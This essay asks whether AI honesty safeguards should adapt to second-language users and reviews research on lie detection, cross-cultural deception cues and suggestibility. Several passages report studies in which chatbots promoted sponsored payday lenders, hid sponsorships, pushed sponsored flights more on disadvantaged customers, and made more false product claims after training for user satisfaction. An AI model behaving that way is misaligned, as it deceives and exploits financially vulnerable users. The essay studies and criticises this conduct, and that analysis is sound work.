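# Should AI honesty safeguards adapt to users who have fewer linguistic cues to deception?

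## The question, its terms and the argument for adapting

Many people question AI models in a language they learned after their first. These are second-language users, while first-language users use the language they grew up with. Honesty safeguards are the rules, training targets and interface features that protect users from false beliefs. The question is whether these safeguards should work the same way for everyone or adapt to users who may miss the small signs that a claim is doubtful, slanted or false. The question also arises for people who share a language with the model but not the culture whose habits of speech the model reproduces.

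Suppose a man who is short of rent money asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies, "Many people in your position find a short-term loan a practical way to get through the month. A lender may be able to approve you today. Some fees can apply, so you might want to look at the terms." Nothing in the answer is false, but it leaves out the price of the loan and whether a lender pays for the suggestion, and its only warning is mild and comes last.

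The worry is that second-language users may miss cues that first-language users catch. A first-language user reading about a loan might recognize a sales pitch, notice that "some fees can apply" is how people talk about fees they would rather not name, and ask for the annual rate. A second-language user of middling proficiency (B1, for example, on the European scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native command) might understand every word and conclude that people like him take these loans, that he will get one, and that the fees are small. He would lack pragmatic competence, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. But it is just as easy to imagine the second-language user reading slowly and looking up "fees" while the first-language user skims.

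The loan answer is invented, but models do write similar ones. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer in serious financial trouble asked models for advice. The models' instructions named payday lenders (firms that make short-term, high-cost loans) as sponsors and asked for promotion only when it was "necessary for the user's benefit". Of the ten models whose rates the paper charts, nine suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the test, in which two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in 200 trials out of 200, and ten models with downloadable weights did so in 958 out of 1,000. OpenAI had begun piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested, and neither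 study showed the answers to human readers, so the results don't show who would believe them.

### What counts as machine deception

Wu and colleagues also ran a flight-booking test and found that no model made a false statement about price, duration or stopovers. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight the customer had not asked about, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A definition of deception limited to false statements would exclude this concealment. Machine deception is therefore better understood as uncorrected output that tends to produce false beliefs in a user, whether or not the system has anything like an intention.

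The definition covers more than plain falsehoods. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts misleading output into types and gives examples, most of them from a real model. Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an assistant praises a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. Unverified claims are stated confidently without supporting evidence. Sycophancy is flattery and insincere agreement, which can leave users with a false view of their own plans. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and they complicate this question because they look just like honest hedges. A hedge, such as "I think" or "may", lowers expressed certainty, and a strengthener, such as "definitely", raises it. The "may" in the loan answer could be a fair report of uncertainty about approval or a way to raise the user's hopes of getting the money without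 promising it.

Spotting these things is hard for anybody. Liang and colleagues asked people to label such texts in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, and their agreement was close to chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The figures are not broken down by participants' language, but they count against assuming that first-language users reliably detect slant while second-language users miss it.

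The contested part of the definition is whether deception must be intentional. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes wording for the European law, would define deception as an intentional act by the system, aimed at distorting a user's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Two surveys do not require intent. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs "as a way of promoting an outcome different than seeking the truth". It does not require a goal of deceiving because it is controversial whether today's systems have goals at all. *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by a signal's effect on its receiver, provided the effect serves the system's objectives. American consumer law uses a similar test. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), which set out the agency's enforcement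 policy, a claim or omission is judged by whether it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

Protecting readers doesn't require settling whether a system intends to deceive, since the borrower ends up with the same false belief either way. Training can also produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. Liang and colleagues tested a small Llama model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it still claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% after. Intention would matter for assigning blame, or for predicting whether a system misleads more when nobody is checking. If intention is left out, an honest mistake stated too firmly counts as machine deception, whereas both surveys would exclude some of those mistakes.

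### Three safeguards, and three things "adapt" could mean

Disclosure gives users facts they need to weigh an answer: that they are talking to a machine, that a lender paid for the mention, and what the loan costs. Hedging matches the certainty of an answer's wording to the evidence behind it. Limits on manipulation forbid influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for eight cues of such influence, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation because they take both to be deliberate. If intention is left open, either can occur without the other. A model can mislead by mistake, and it can frighten someone into a loan using only true statements.

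To "adapt" these safeguards could mean changing how strict the honesty standard is. A model might, for instance, tell comforting simplifications to users who would struggle with the full story. This is the least attractive reading, and one major developer rules it out for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, bars even white lies, and it counts technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the forbidden ways of creating a false impression. (An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, such as the suggestion that "some fees" are small fees.)

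Adapting could instead mean changing how a model expresses information while keeping the standard fixed. Anthropic's document allows this. In its example of a person whose pet died of a preventable illness, Claude may choose what to emphasise and how to frame it kindly, as long as it doesn't deceive. The clause on calibration gives a stronger argument for adapting, because it tells Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and what a sentence conveys depends partly on who reads it. If one reader takes "it is not unlikely" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 20%, a model that uses the phrase with both has met the standard with at most one of them. A fixed standard then requires different words for different readers. The FTC reasons similarly about sellers. When a claim targets a particular group, it asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it, and its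 examples include children, the terminally ill and doctors reading drug advertisements.

Adapting could also mean changing how much protection against persuasion a user gets. A chatbot might not promote loans to some users, or might make them wait before it shows an application link. Unlike rewording, this deprives the user of an offer or argument that other people still receive.

### Telling true from false, and being ready to believe

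"Bad at spotting deception" can refer to poor discrimination or to response bias. Discrimination is how well a judge tells true statements from false ones. Response bias is the judge's tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the statement. Most people lean towards belief, which is a listener's normal state according to truth-default theory.

Suppose three readers each see 100 true claims and 100 false ones and say which they accept. Psychologists call an accepted true claim a hit and an accepted false claim a false alarm. The standard measure of discrimination, which Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use for news headlines, is

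d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A reader who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The companion measure of response bias is c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and the further it falls below zero, the readier the reader is to believe.

| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct judgments out of 200 | d′ | c |
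|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 140 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| B | 90 | 57 | 133 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

For reader A, the difference is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Reader B's is about the same (1.28 − 0.18), but B is more trusting. Reader C is about as trusting as A but much worse at telling true claims from false ones (0.52 − 0). In a study that counted only the falsehoods each reader believed, B would look the worst of the three, with 57, even though B can tell true from false as well as A can.

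B and C need different help. A general warning to be careful could move B to A's position, where B would drop 17 false beliefs and lose 10 true ones. If the same warning made C, too, wary enough to accept only 40 of the false claims, C's discrimination would still be 0.5, so C would accept about 61 of the true ones. C would then have dropped 10 false beliefs and lost 9 true ones, which is hardly worth doing. C needs better cues to deception, meaning features that occur more often, or less often, in misleading statements than in honest ones. C also needs those cues in a readable form, such as the annual rate as a number or the words "this lender pays us".

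Real readers differ in these ways. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged news headlines. People with more formal education did not show clearly better discrimination, but they were slightly more ready to call headlines true, a small step from A towards B. The paper also describes a training exercise that seemed to make people better at catching misinformation but only made them more inclined to call everything false. Fluent English speakers can have low discrimination too. In the first of Hubeny and colleagues' two studies, American participants who reported being fluent had an average d′ of 0.52, about the same as C's, though they were far more suspicious than C and accepted only 46% of the true headlines. Neither paper varied the language of the headlines, or the reader's language or proficiency.

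### The argument in five premises

The case for adapting runs as follows.

1. Some groups of users are worse at recognising deception in the language they are using.
2. This holds for machine deception, and not only for lies told by people.
3. An adjusted safeguard would reduce the harm at acceptable cost.
4. The right users can be reached.
5. Adjusting is compatible with respect for them.

If all five premises hold, honesty safeguards should adapt. The argument depends on every one of them, so it is more fragile than it looks. Five independent premises that are each 80% likely have only about a one-in-three chance of all being true.

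The opening premise could refer to B's trouble or C's, and there is an early reason to doubt it if it refers to C's. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, had English-speaking students in Sydney judge German speakers they could not understand, and had native German speakers do a similar task, so the judges' language varied while the speakers' stayed the same. Individuals in neither group differed reliably in their ability to tell lies from truths. This fits an earlier meta-analysis of 247 samples, in which people differed more consistently in how much they trusted speakers than in how well they judged them. The lack of reliable individual differences is weaker evidence against the premise than it may seem, because a handicap shared by everyone in a group would lower the whole group's score without making its members differ from one another.

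For machines, the evidence from Akbulut and colleagues is only suggestive. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one side of a choice about public policy, money or health. Outcomes in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the policies under discussion and the sums at stake also varied by country, so the differences cannot be attributed to language or proficiency.

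A system that can identify the users who need more protection can also identify those who are easiest to sell to. Models already adjust to what they infer about a person. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, they recommended the more expensive sponsored ticket to apparently well-off customers 64% of the time and to apparently poor ones 49% of the time. That difference favoured the poor customers, but others did not. When a customer had asked for a different airline, Llama 4 Maverick, prompted to reason first, brought up the sponsored flight with 53% of the disadvantaged customers and 31% of the privileged ones.

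How much the argument depends on the fifth premise, about respect, varies with the kind of adapting proposed. The case for withholding offers from people because of how they write English depends on it far more than the case for rewording an answer so that it conveys the same thing to more people. Withholding offers is also open to the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

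The five premises do not mention an alternative to adapting, a universal default, which is a safeguard designed for the users who need it most and given to everyone. It removes the need to identify those users and most of the problem of respect, so anyone arguing for adapting has to show that adapting does better. Maier and colleagues' main result suggests how effective a universal default can be. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored flight recommendations from the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. An operator could give every user such a table unasked, without guessing at anyone's proficiency. The table might do less for the man who is short of rent. Maier and colleagues expect AI literacy and price-comparison sites to curb overpriced flights, but they do not think either will contain the promotion of payday loans, and for that they look to the models'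 own safety training.

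## Cues to deception and how they differ between cultures

The case for adapting assumes that some users miss cues to deception that others catch. That loss would be serious if the cues were reliable. Psychologists have looked for reliable cues for decades, usually by recording people who lie or tell the truth and asking strangers to say which is which. The results are discouraging for speakers of any language.

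### How much the cues help

In 2003 the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis of cues to deception, statistically pooling 1,338 estimates from earlier studies. The estimates covered 158 cues, including averted eyes, fidgeting and missing detail. Most cues had only a weak link with lying, and many had no discernible link.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying after a brief encounter, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which works out at a d′ of about 0.2. Reader C, the weakest of the three imaginary readers in the earlier table, had a d′ of 0.5.

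These numbers put a rough limit on how much accuracy listeners can lose by missing cues. If they lost every cue and had to guess, they would go from 54 correct judgments in a hundred to 50. They could do worse only by misreading cues, for instance by taking a sign of nerves for a sign of lying. Bond and DePaulo object to calling people hopeless at detecting lies, since the effect (about 0.40 standard deviations) is larger than most in social psychology. But they measure it against the differences between judges, which are small, and it still amounts to four more correct judgments in a hundred.

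Law and colleagues report that the same two researchers measured those differences in their later meta-analysis of 247 samples. They used coefficient alpha, which is near 0 when a judge's score on some statements doesn't predict that judge's score on others. Researchers usually want about 0.70. Alpha was 0.13 for the ability to tell lies from truths, 0.43 for readiness to believe, and 0.75 for how credible a speaker seems. Whether a lie succeeds therefore depends much more on who tells it than on who hears it. Judges who were good at recognising truths were no better than others at recognising lies (the correlation was −0.09).

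*The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports an exception. University students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Their performance was highly consistent between sessions when they watched children answer yes-no questions about a misdeed, but not when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. So people may have a stable skill at detecting some kinds of lies. A chatbot's answer about loans is presumably more like the adults' accounts.

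*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examines whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the right cues are too weak to help much. Its first analysis, of 66 cues in 153 samples, showed that judges suspect people who seem incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Overall, it concludes that weak cues are the main problem, because the impressions that make people suspicious overlap a good deal with those that liars really give. This counts against teaching second-language users the cues that first-language users rely on, since first-language users themselves are only 54% accurate.

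### Whether understanding the words matters

Most of this research mixes what people say with how they look and sound while saying it, and only the words apply to a chatbot. The words may matter more, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them.

Law and colleagues' experiments are a crude test of how well people detect lies in a language they don't understand. Australian students judged whether people speaking German were lying and got 45.4% right, which is below chance. They did no better when they could hear the speakers than when they watched them on mute. Native German speakers doing a similar task got 55.7% right. Taken at face value, not understanding the language lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, more than double the ceiling above.

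The gap between the German and Australian scores probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The German score comes from 18 clips, of which the Australians had seen only three. In the German study, the share of judges who got a speaker right ranged from 18% for the hardest speaker to 90% for the easiest, so a different set of speakers could produce or remove a ten-point gap. The two groups also differed in country and age as well as in language. The researchers dropped the three students who were fluent in German from the Australian analysis, so it included no second-language users comparable to someone with B1 English, who understands most of what a chatbot writes.

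Understanding a speaker's words can even make lies harder to detect. Law and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage, detected lies better than a comparison group that did no better than chance. Presumably the liars' words helped mislead the comparison group.

### How lies come to light

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, explains how people manage despite being so poor at detecting lies. According to the theory, listeners believe what they hear without considering that it might be false, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with something they know, or a warning from a friend. If the suspicion is strong enough, they look for evidence and decide based on what they find. Otherwise they go back to believing. Levine thinks this is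 sensible because most of what people hear is honest, and constant suspicion would lead them to reject many true statements.

The theory also predicts that people will rarely catch lies by watching the liar. When Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered, most said they had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and they often found out long after the lie.

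The standard experiment leaves nearly all of that out. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, and the judges had to decide on the spot, with nothing to check. The 54% measures how well people read strangers, so we can infer little from it about how well they do with time and a search engine. Content seems to be a better guide when people use it systematically. Law and colleagues cite work in which methods of analysing what a speaker says raised accuracy to 71%. They also note that interrogators get clearer differences between liars and truth-tellers when they hold back their evidence until late in an interview.

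The man who is short of rent has no face to read, so he would be better protected by knowing roughly what payday loans cost, or by having a reason to look it up. A first-language user who grew up in the country may well have learned this from advertisements, relatives or a bad experience, but a recent immigrant may not have, even with excellent English. If so, the immigrant's disadvantage is a lack of local knowledge rather than difficulty reading cues, and it would depend more on length of residence than on English proficiency. None of the lie-detection studies here tested that possibility.

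### What people everywhere believe about liars

The largest survey on the subject suggests that people across cultures share beliefs about liars, rather than each culture having its own lore that outsiders lack. TCU Magazine's *Is this man lying?* describes how the psychologist Charles Bond, DePaulo's co-author, and a team of 90 scientists asked almost 5,000 people in 75 countries, speaking 43 languages, what they believe about liars. The most common belief, from the United States to Africa and the South Pacific, was that liars look away. Participants differed in both country and language, but the survey did not ask them to judge whether anyone was lying.

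The belief is also wrong, because looking away doesn't correlate with lying, so a newcomer isn't missing much. Bond and DePaulo think the stereotype comes from a double standard in which people see their own lies as minor and practical but imagine other liars as ashamed and afraid of exposure, and so expect them to fidget and avoid eye contact. A person telling a small lie has no reason to look tormented and usually passes as honest.

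### Lies told by people from different cultures

People who share beliefs about liars may still lie in different ways. Taylor, Larner and colleagues (2017), in *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others*, tested this on written lies, which are closer to a chatbot's output than filmed ones. A well-known finding is that liars use fewer first-person pronouns ("I") and more third-person ones ("they"), and the usual explanation is that they want to distance themselves from the lie. But nearly all the evidence came from Western participants. The researchers reasoned that a liar in a culture that puts the group before the individual might care more about keeping family and friends out of the story, and would then say "I" more often.

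The researchers recruited 320 people through community and religious centres in north-west England, with 80 in each of four groups: Black African, South Asian, White European (mostly Polish) and White British. Everyone outside the White British group was a first-generation immigrant. Participants worked in pairs from the same group, and each wrote one true and one false account in English. Half described a real event from the past year and an invented one. The other half argued for an opinion they held strongly and then for the opposite view. The researchers promised £5 to each writer who fooled their partner and another £5 to the centre, but everyone received £10 in the end. A computer program counted the percentage of words in each category.

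When they lied about experiences, the groups' language changed in different directions. The Black African writers increased their use of "I" the most and the White British writers the least, with the South Asian and White European groups in between. The order was roughly reversed for "they". Relative to the same person's truths, lies contained progressively fewer details of things seen, heard or located in space, and more details about people and relationships, from the Black African to the White British group. Neither pattern appeared in lies about opinions, where writers in every group used more positive and fewer negative emotion words than in their honest arguments.

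A reader who had learned that honest people say "I" would therefore be slightly wrong about some writers. Taylor and colleagues note that a method popular with American federal agencies teaches analysts a similar rule. But the differences are small (correlations between 0.15 and 0.25), and the researchers doubt that an interviewer would notice them. If people can't detect a cue without software, coming from a culture where it is reversed puts them at little disadvantage.

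The study compared writers from different cultures who all wrote in the same language. It did not formally test their proficiency, but measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and coherence showed no trend across the groups that could explain the result. It also does not report how accurately the partners judged one another. A chatbot may not show these patterns, because it has no family to keep out of a story, although it learned to write from people who do.

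### Judging people from another culture

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people judge liars from other cultures. In *Liars R Us or R We*, Bond (2011) recalls his first such experiment, with Adnan Atoum, in which Americans and Jordanians watched silent videotapes of people from both countries. The two groups were about equally able to tell lies from truths within their own culture, but neither could do so across cultures. Yet judges in both countries distrusted people who paused in mid-speech or avoided eye contact. In the cross-cultural judgments, speaker and judge differed in both language and country, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

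Bond later compared the judgments of farmworkers in a remote Indian village with those of American students. His later experiments with Atoum, covering all three countries, had more favourable results, showing that people can detect some lies told by foreigners, but accuracy was still poor. According to Taylor and colleagues, it fell furthest for judges who could hear the speaker but not see them. This suggests that some cues in speech, and not only gestures and eye contact, fail to carry across cultures.

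*An Investigation of Accuracy and Bias in Cross-Cultural Lie Detection* (Castillo, Tyson and Mallard, 2014) found the opposite of a home advantage. In the study, 71 Australian students watched clips of Australians speaking English and of Colombians speaking either Spanish or English. With the sound on, d′ was about 0.17 for Colombians in either language and −0.43 for Australians, which is worse than chance. There were only eight clips of each kind, four true and four false, so the most likely explanation is that the study happened to include a few Australians who lied well or looked shifty while telling the truth. The result therefore shows little about culture, except that any home advantage is small enough for an unlucky choice of speakers to hide it.

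Culture has a clearer effect on whom people suspect. Castillo and colleagues describe Dutch research in which Surinamese participants spoke more slowly, made more speech errors, and smiled and looked away more than native Dutch participants, whether or not they were lying. When actors imitated the two styles, white Dutch police officers found the Surinamese style more suspicious, even from a Dutch actor. This effect harms honest speakers, and it changes how readily people suspect a lie more than how well they tell lies from truth. People who speak in a second language face similar suspicion, but a chatbot's user is the judge rather than the speaker being judged.

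### Where an outsider may lose something

The best evidence that culture affects how readers judge content comes from a study mainly about speakers, *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* (Dando, Taylor and Sandham, 2023). The participants were 48 monolingual British people and 88 Indian students at a British university, whose first language was Hindi and who rated their English as good. Each had to deliver a package. The truth-tellers found that the recipient was late and spent about 15 minutes in a café with a member of the research team. The liars forged a signature and took £5 from a wallet, then had ten minutes to prepare a story about having been in the café. An interviewer questioned everyone about the missing money. About half the Indian students answered in Hindi and the others in English.

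British postgraduates, who spoke only English, then read the transcripts, including English translations of the Hindi interviews. They counted the details and rated how plausible each account was on a seven-point scale.

| Interview | Details in true accounts | Details in false accounts | Plausibility of true accounts | Plausibility of false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, in English | 63 | 27 | 5.22 | 2.92 |
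| Indian, in Hindi | 71 | 24 | 4.35 | 3.82 |
| Indian, in English | 66 | 23 | 3.90 | 3.09 |

Liars gave far fewer details than truth-tellers in every group, and speaking a second language did not reduce the difference. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, since the truth-tellers had 15 minutes of real coffee and conversation to describe and the liars had to make theirs up. Even so, the Indian accounts contained at least as strong a cue as the British ones. Yet the raters' plausibility scores for truths and lies differed by 2.3 points for British accounts, and by only 0.5 points for Indian accounts in Hindi and 0.8 for those in English.

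Dando and colleagues suggest that the raters' own background may be responsible. This would fit the idea that judging plausibility depends on knowing how things normally go, such as what people order in a café, how they talk about it, and which details they mention. But the use of different interviewers for the British and Indian participants could also be responsible, or the Indian liars may have told better stories. Having Indian raters read the same transcripts would have settled the question, but the study had none. It varied the speakers' culture and language but not the judges' language, proficiency or country.

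This narrows the opening premise. Second-language users lose little by missing cues in demeanour or in the small verbal habits of liars, because first-language users gain so little from them. But they may still be worse at judging whether the content is plausible. If British readers can lose most of their sense of what is plausible when the speakers are Indian, an Indian reader may lose something similar when a chatbot writes like a British or American salesman. The man who needs rent money, for example, might find nothing odd in an answer that mentions "some fees" without giving a figure, if lenders in the country he comes from charge little or if nobody there would expect a price until later.

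## Judging speakers in a second language

Most experiments on lying in a second language vary the speaker's language, whereas this question concerns the language of the person judging. In a typical experiment, people who learned English late lie or tell the truth on camera, and fluent English speakers decide whom to believe. The results could help a border officer or a jury. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers in a second language is in the opposite position, because the chatbot writes fluently and the reader is the judge. Few studies vary the judge's language, so a paper reporting that people detect lies less well in a second language may mean the speaker's second language.

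### When the speaker uses a second language

In the most informative study of speakers, *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues (2018) staged a border check and interviewed 52 people in English. Half were native speakers and half were students who had come to England to improve their English. Honest participants answered questions about their own identity, while liars answered questions about a false one they had memorised. 128 students who had lived in Britain all their lives each judged 12 interviews, half of them with liars. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told liars from honest speakers, was 0.21 for native speakers and −0.20 for second-language speakers. The negative score means they believed second-language liars slightly more often than honest second-language speakers.

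The researchers also varied whether judges received the full video, the video without sound, the sound alone or a typed transcript. With second-language speakers, accuracy fell below chance only in the two versions with sound. Judges who read transcripts or watched silent video did about as well as guessing. Something in how these speakers sounded, most likely their accents, seems to have misled the judges. A chatbot's text has no accent, so this particular loss of accuracy shouldn't carry over to it.

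Other findings conflict on whether liars are harder to catch when they speak a second language. Solodukhin, in *The effect of target language proficiency on deception detection among undergraduate students*, had 132 observers judge 56 speakers at four levels of English, and the observers did worst with the beginners. Palo Alto University summarises a study that also compared four levels but found the least proficient speakers easiest to judge. Castillo and colleagues found that it made no difference whether their speakers used a first or a second language. A systematic review, *Observers' accuracy in detecting deception in non‐native speakers versus native speakers* (2022), included 11 studies. Judges told second-language speakers' lies from their truths better than chance in only four samples.

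One reason for the disagreement may be that a second language affects liars and honest speakers in similar ways. Lying and speaking a second language both take effort, so a person doing both might give the lie away. In the border check, second-language liars reported more difficulty explaining their answers than honest second-language speakers did (4.6 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale), while lying made no reliable difference to native speakers. But an honest person searching for a word can look just as strained. The quality of the evidence also varies. Cheng and Broadhurst (2005) found no sign that a second language felt more demanding to speakers, but Akehurst and colleagues note that the pair reported no statistical tests. Akehurst and colleagues also criticise several studies, including Evans and Michael (2014), for not establishing for certain who was lying.

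The results on trust are more consistent. In *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers* (Da Silva and Leach, 2013), 51 students watched 30 clips of people lying or telling the truth about a transgression. The students tended to believe native speakers and disbelieve second-language speakers. Most studies in the 2022 review found the same pattern. In the border check, the judges tended to believe native speakers but had no leaning either way for the others. Even in the study where judges were most accurate with the least proficient speakers, they trusted those speakers less than fluent ones.

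Two common explanations have different implications for chatbots. One is that second-language speakers tend to hesitate, fidget and repeat themselves, especially when nervous, and people expect liars to do these things. If this is right, a chatbot has an advantage, since it writes fluently and shows none of those signs. The other is that people more readily believe statements that are easy to understand, and accented speech takes more effort. That could apply to readers too, because a paragraph that is easy for a first-language reader may be difficult for someone at B1 level. If so, second-language users would be *more* suspicious of a chatbot than first-language users are, which is the opposite of the worry behind the opening premise.

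### When the judge uses a second language

*Observers' Language Proficiencies and the Detection of Non‐native Speakers' Deception* (Leach, Snellings and Gazaille, 2017) comes closest to testing this. The speakers were native and non-native English speakers, filmed as they lied or told the truth about having cheated on a test, and the 284 judges were also a mix of native and non-native speakers. The judges were more accurate about native speakers, but their own English proficiency had no effect on how well they told lies from truths.

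That result counts against the premise only if the study could have detected a difference, and first-language judges, with an average d′ of about 0.2, have little accuracy to lose. In the border check, individual judges' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.65. Suppose that the scores in the cheating study varied as much, and that half of its judges were second-language users. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would then be

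0.65 × √(1/142 + 1/142) ≈ 0.08

With that margin, the study would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 0.2 to zero, but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall to 0.1. It is fair evidence that second-language judges keep some of their ability to detect deception, but weak evidence that they keep all of it.

The findings on response bias are harder to use because two accounts of them contradict each other. According to the published abstract, judges were more inclined to believe speakers as the speakers' proficiency increased. A thesis from Leach's university, *The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection*, reports that judges were more likely to call speakers truthful as the speakers' proficiency decreased. The thesis also had 284 judges, and it used Da Silva and Leach's films of people who had or hadn't lied about cheating, so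 the two abstracts almost certainly describe the same experiment. Either one abstract has the direction wrong or a later analysis reversed the result. Neither abstract gives the size of the effect.

A designer of safeguards would need to know which version is right. If the thesis is right, second-language users resemble the trusting reader B in the earlier table, and a general warning could help them. If the journal article is right, they are already warier than first-language users, and the same warning would make them reject even more true statements. The article is somewhat more credible because it was peer reviewed and its finding fits the idea that people believe what is easy to process. But reviewers can miss a reversed sign in an abstract, so it would be rash to base a safeguard on either version.

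Law and colleagues tested a more extreme case, with 123 Australian judges who understood no German. The judges were right 44.1% of the time when they could see and hear the German speakers, 46.5% with the sound off and 45.5% with sound alone. They scored 52.0% on emotional topics such as abortion and 38.8% on neutral ones such as popular culture, but each of these two figures rests on only six clips, so the gap may not be reliable. The researchers suspect that the overall score fell below chance because some liars happened to look honest and some honest speakers didn't.

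In the same experiments, the Australians called 49% of the statements true, while the 117 native German judges in the comparison study called 55% true. This slightly supports the journal's version, in which people who understand less believe less. But the two groups judged mostly different clips, which could explain this gap too, and the researchers thought it inappropriate to combine the groups in one analysis.

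### From filmed strangers to written answers

As in most lie-detection experiments, the judges in these studies had nothing to check the statements against. If the statements themselves contain almost no usable information, good English cannot help anyone detect lies. Finding that judges of high and low proficiency do equally badly is then weak evidence that proficiency makes no difference when there is more information to use.

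The transcripts in the border check are the closest thing in these experiments to a chatbot's output, because the judges had only typed words to go on. All of the judges were reading in their first language and still did no better than chance, whether or not the person interviewed was a native speaker. But the interviews were about personal identity, and the judges had no passport to compare with the answers.

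An answer about a payday loan is different, because a reader can compare its claims with a lender's website or notice that the price is missing. Both could be much harder for a person with weaker English, who might overlook the omission or struggle to find and read the lender's terms. Text also helps such a reader in ways a film does not, because it stays on the screen and a translation tool can translate it.

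The video studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether second-language users can tell true claims from false ones when the content contains useful clues. They are a slightly better guide to how readily these users believe claims, which can be measured even when the statements contain no useful information. However, the main study of judges produced two opposite results on readiness to believe.

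### Leading questions in a second language

People can also adopt false beliefs because someone leads them to, without ever considering whether that person is lying. This is closer to manipulation, and researchers have studied it in witnesses to crimes. In *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*, Raver, Lindholm and colleagues (2023) showed a silent 36-second film of a stabbing to 121 native Swedish speakers recruited in Sweden. They then interviewed them over Zoom, randomly assigning each person to Swedish or English. The study thus varied the interview language while keeping first language and country of recruitment the same.

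The interviewer asked 20 questions, 15 of them leading. One was whether the attacker had stabbed the victim two or three times, when the film showed a single stab. The interviewer then told all the witnesses that some of their answers were wrong, regardless of what they had said, and asked every question again. The method measures how often people go along with a false suggestion and how often they change their answers under pressure.

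| Average score (possible range) | Interview in Swedish | Interview in English |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted at first (0–15) | 2.27 | 2.35 |
| Suggestions accepted after criticism (0–15) | 3.12 | 2.60 |
| Answers changed after criticism (0–20) | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Total suggestibility (0–35) | 4.31 | 4.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and after the criticism the witnesses using English were, if anything, slightly harder to lead. The researchers had predicted that they would be easier to lead, reasoning that speaking a second language takes mental effort that people need to resist suggestion. An earlier and smaller Swedish study, by Alm and colleagues (2019), had found that witnesses using English gave in to leading questions more often, though it did not include the second round. A modest effect is still possible, since the newer study's first-round estimates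 are compatible with English doing anything from lowering the odds of accepting a suggestion by about a quarter to raising them by about a third.

The witnesses may also have had an easier time than many chatbot users. Only four of the 60 people in the English group who rated their proficiency chose "basic", and the researchers had excluded people who were both proficient and fully comfortable speaking English. The interviewer was using a second language too, which may have kept the questions simple. The witnesses had also seen the film, so they could compare each suggestion with their own memory. The man asking about a loan can't do that if he has never borrowed from a payday lender.

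Raver and colleagues also point out that interviewers often rephrase questions for people with limited English, who may take the repetition as a sign that their first answer was wrong and change it. A chatbot that restated a recommendation in simpler words each time a user hesitated could create the same kind of pressure, even if the rewording was meant only to clarify.

In a second part of the study, 202 other native Swedish speakers each watched one interview and rated how credible the witness was. Witnesses who spoke English averaged 4.51 out of 7, against 4.85 for those who spoke Swedish, although the two groups of witnesses had remembered the film about equally well. This may be another case of people distrusting second-language speakers, but the observers who watched the English interviews were also listening in a second language, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected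 their ratings.

There is also evidence that a second language can protect people from being misled. In *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring*, Grant, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested two predictions. If using a foreign language mainly adds to mental load, people should be less able to catch errors and form more false memories. They should form fewer if it makes them less willing to trust what comes easily to mind, because they would check more.

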